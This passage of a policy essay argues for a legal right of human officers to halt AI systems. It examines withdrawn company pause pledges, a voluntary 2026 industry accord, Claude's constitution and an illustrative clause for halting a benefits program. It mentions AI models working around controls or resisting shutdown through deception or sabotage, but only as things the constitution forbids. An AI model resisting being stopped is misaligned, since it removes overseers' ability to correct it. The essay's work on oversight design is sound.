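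A company can easily withdraw a promise that no outsider controls. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But such a promise is most useful when keeping it hurts the company, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to change it. The law offers little protection. The FTC can act against a company that deceives the public by breaking its published promises, but one that openly withdraws a promise first is probably not deceiving anyone.

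Joint promises can have the same weakness. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that its controls work, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee this work.

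None of the commitments gives anyone the power to stop a model. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company remedies any problems they find. But even if a halt were the obvious remedy, the Accord gives neither the team nor the auditor any way to overrule a chief executive who prefers to fix the model while it keeps running. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same fault. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law. If Congress does so, it could add a power to halt.

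Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, its AI model. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and the company uses it in training. It is not a constitution in the legal sense. It tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems. Claude may object to being stopped, but should not resist through deception or sabotage.

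Claude's constitution could make a halt easier to carry out, because a model that accepts being stopped is less likely to work around the controls. But the document gives no overseer an enforceable right. If the benefits agency used Claude and the manager forbade the officer to halt it, she could not sue him for violating Claude's constitution. A well-behaved model would not settle the dispute by stopping whenever she wanted, since it would also have to consider whether she had the authority. Anthropic can also revise the document, and training may not make the model follow it perfectly.

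### An illustrative clause

The officer's right belongs mainly in a statute, because only a law can bind her employer, the provider and the people who might sue her. Contracts can specify the technical details and partly protect her until a legislature acts. The clause below is an example for the benefits program and does not come from any existing law or bill.

*Illustrative clause: halting the benefits program*

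1. Holder. The agency must appoint at least two trained officers for every working day. Any one of them may halt the program.
2. Scope. An officer may halt the whole program or its decisions on one kind of claim. A halt does not authorise anyone to delete data or transfer control of accounts.
3. No reasons required. An officer may halt the program whenever she suspects a fault. She needs nobody's consent and need not give a reason beforehand. The agency and the provider must carry out the halt at once.
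4. Protection. Nobody may penalise an officer for a halt, or for an honest failure to halt. A dismissal on either ground is void. The agency must exclude halted days from performance targets, and any claim for losses from a halt lies against the agency alone. After a careless halt, the agency may require further training. If an officer repeatedly shows poor judgment, the independent reviewer may let the agency move her to another post at the same pay.
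5. Safe state. The program must finish the claim it is deciding, save its records and stop. The agency must alert every connected system, continue existing and approved payments, hold unsent refusals until a caseworker has checked them, and decide urgent claims within one working day.
6. Record. The agency must preserve the program's logs. Within one working day, and before she learns what the engineers have found, the officer must write down what she noticed. She may write that she cannot explain her suspicion.
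7. Restart. A halt ends after two working days, or sooner if the officer agrees and the engineers have found no fault. An independent reviewer, whom the agency must name in advance, may extend it. If the engineers find a fault, the halt lasts until the repaired program passes tests that include the affected kind of claim. Two authorised people must carry out any restart.
8. Misuse. It is an offence to halt the program, or to pressure an officer to halt it, while knowing of no reason to suspect a fault, or to forge an order to halt. Scheduled drills are exempt. An officer who commits this offence loses the protection of paragraph 4. Only a court or independent tribunal may find that she has done so, on clear evidence, and she keeps her job and pay until it decides. The reviewer may suspend her power to halt in the meantime.

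Suppose an update raises the program's error rate to 20%, and the officer halts it on Tuesday morning because the refusals look odd. Her manager wants to restart it that afternoon to meet the monthly target, but paragraph 7 prevents him. The engineers find the fault on Wednesday, and the repaired program passes its tests in time to restart the following Tuesday. If enough caseworkers are available, the five-day halt prevents about 400 errors. But if the engineers had found nothing by Wednesday evening, the faulty program would have restarted on Thursday unless the reviewer had extended the halt. The clause therefore depends heavily on a reviewer who is available at short notice and will read the officer's account.

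Suppose refusals double one week because hundreds of students apply for a benefit that students can't receive. The program is right to refuse them, but the officer doesn't know about the students and halts it. The engineers check the program within a day and find no fault, and she agrees to a restart. By then, caseworkers have made about 15 more errors than the program would have. If the agency has kept only ten caseworkers, 375 people also wait longer for a decision. They bear most of the harm from her mistake, since the law may not compensate them for a short delay. Her manager is allowed to explain about the students, but not to lower her rating.

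In the last case, an officer in a pay dispute orders a halt to the program on Friday morning, although she has no reason to suspect a fault. The program stops anyway, because the clause doesn't let anyone examine her motives first. She must then write an account, but a single false account may not be enough to expose her. If she messaged a colleague about her plan, the agency can probably prove misuse and dismiss her.

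But the program restarts by Tuesday morning whether or not anyone can prove what she did. If she halts it again that day, the agency can bring a case against her and ask the reviewer to suspend her power to halt it while the tribunal considers the case. The other officer on duty can still halt the program if it develops a real fault.
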